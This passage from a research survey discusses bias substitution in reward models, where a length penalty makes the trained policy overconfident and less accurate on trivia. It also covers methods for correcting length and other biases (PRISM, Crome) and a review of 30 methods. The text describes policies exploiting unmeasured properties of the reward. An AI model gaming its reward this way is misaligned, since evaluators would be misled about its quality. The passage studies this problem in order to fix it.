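| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and there was no clear change in sycophancy. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage.

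It is less certain that the policy replaced one bias with another. Recent Skywork reward models were among those with almost no correlation between length and reward, so there may have been little length bias to remove. In that case, a fixed penalty would have added a new incentive to be brief. Hedging also takes words, so a policy trained to be brief may drop it even if the reward model does not favour confidence. Repeating the experiment with a reward that does not depend on confidence would help separate these explanations.

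Lamparth and colleagues also retested a correction by Huang and others, which is applied after training to remove the overall correlation between length and reward. Across all AlpacaEval answers, it reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four recent reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias. When each reward model picked the best of several answers, the length-corrected win rate fell with the correction in two cases and rose in two others.

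They then reviewed 30 published methods and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Five showed lower quality in at least one setting, twelve reported better policies but measured too few other properties, and thirteen didn't measure the quality of a policy's answers. Kim and colleagues, whose method is discussed above, measured how often their policies won and how long the answers were, but a shorter answer that wins more often could still be overconfident.

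Robinson and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they gave SimCLR harder negatives, which improved its representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. The mechanisms differ, though, because SimCLR's image vectors lost colour information (Proposition 2), whereas in bias substitution the policy's behaviour can change while the reward model's other preferences stay the same. Bias substitution is also not evidence for the strong hypothesis, since Lamparth and colleagues' argument applies to any numerical reward, including one from a checklist or a model trained on ratings.

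### Correcting several biases together

One response is to correct several biases at once. PRISM can penalise any number of listed properties. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train the reward to stay the same when an irrelevant property changes. They target length, sycophancy, discrimination and misleading associations with particular concepts together. In the example above, removing the rewards for both length and confidence would leave average length and average confidence unchanged.

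This works only for properties that someone has thought to list. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* tries to avoid the problem by listing what makes an answer good instead. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to identify qualities such as factual accuracy, then weaken them in good answers and strengthen them in bad ones. Pairing each answer with its rewrite teaches the reward model to notice the quality that changed. Crome also matches pairs of answers with unrelated questions, so that differences that would matter for the original question no longer do. These pairs can act as ties, as defined in the table at the start of this section, if the rewriting has also varied the surface features.

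Lamparth and colleagues reply that correcting several biases doesn't solve the problem if researchers check the result only on a fixed set of answers. They recommend testing each correction with at least two starting policies and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. Even then, a good result covers only the measured properties, and the policy may be exploiting another one.
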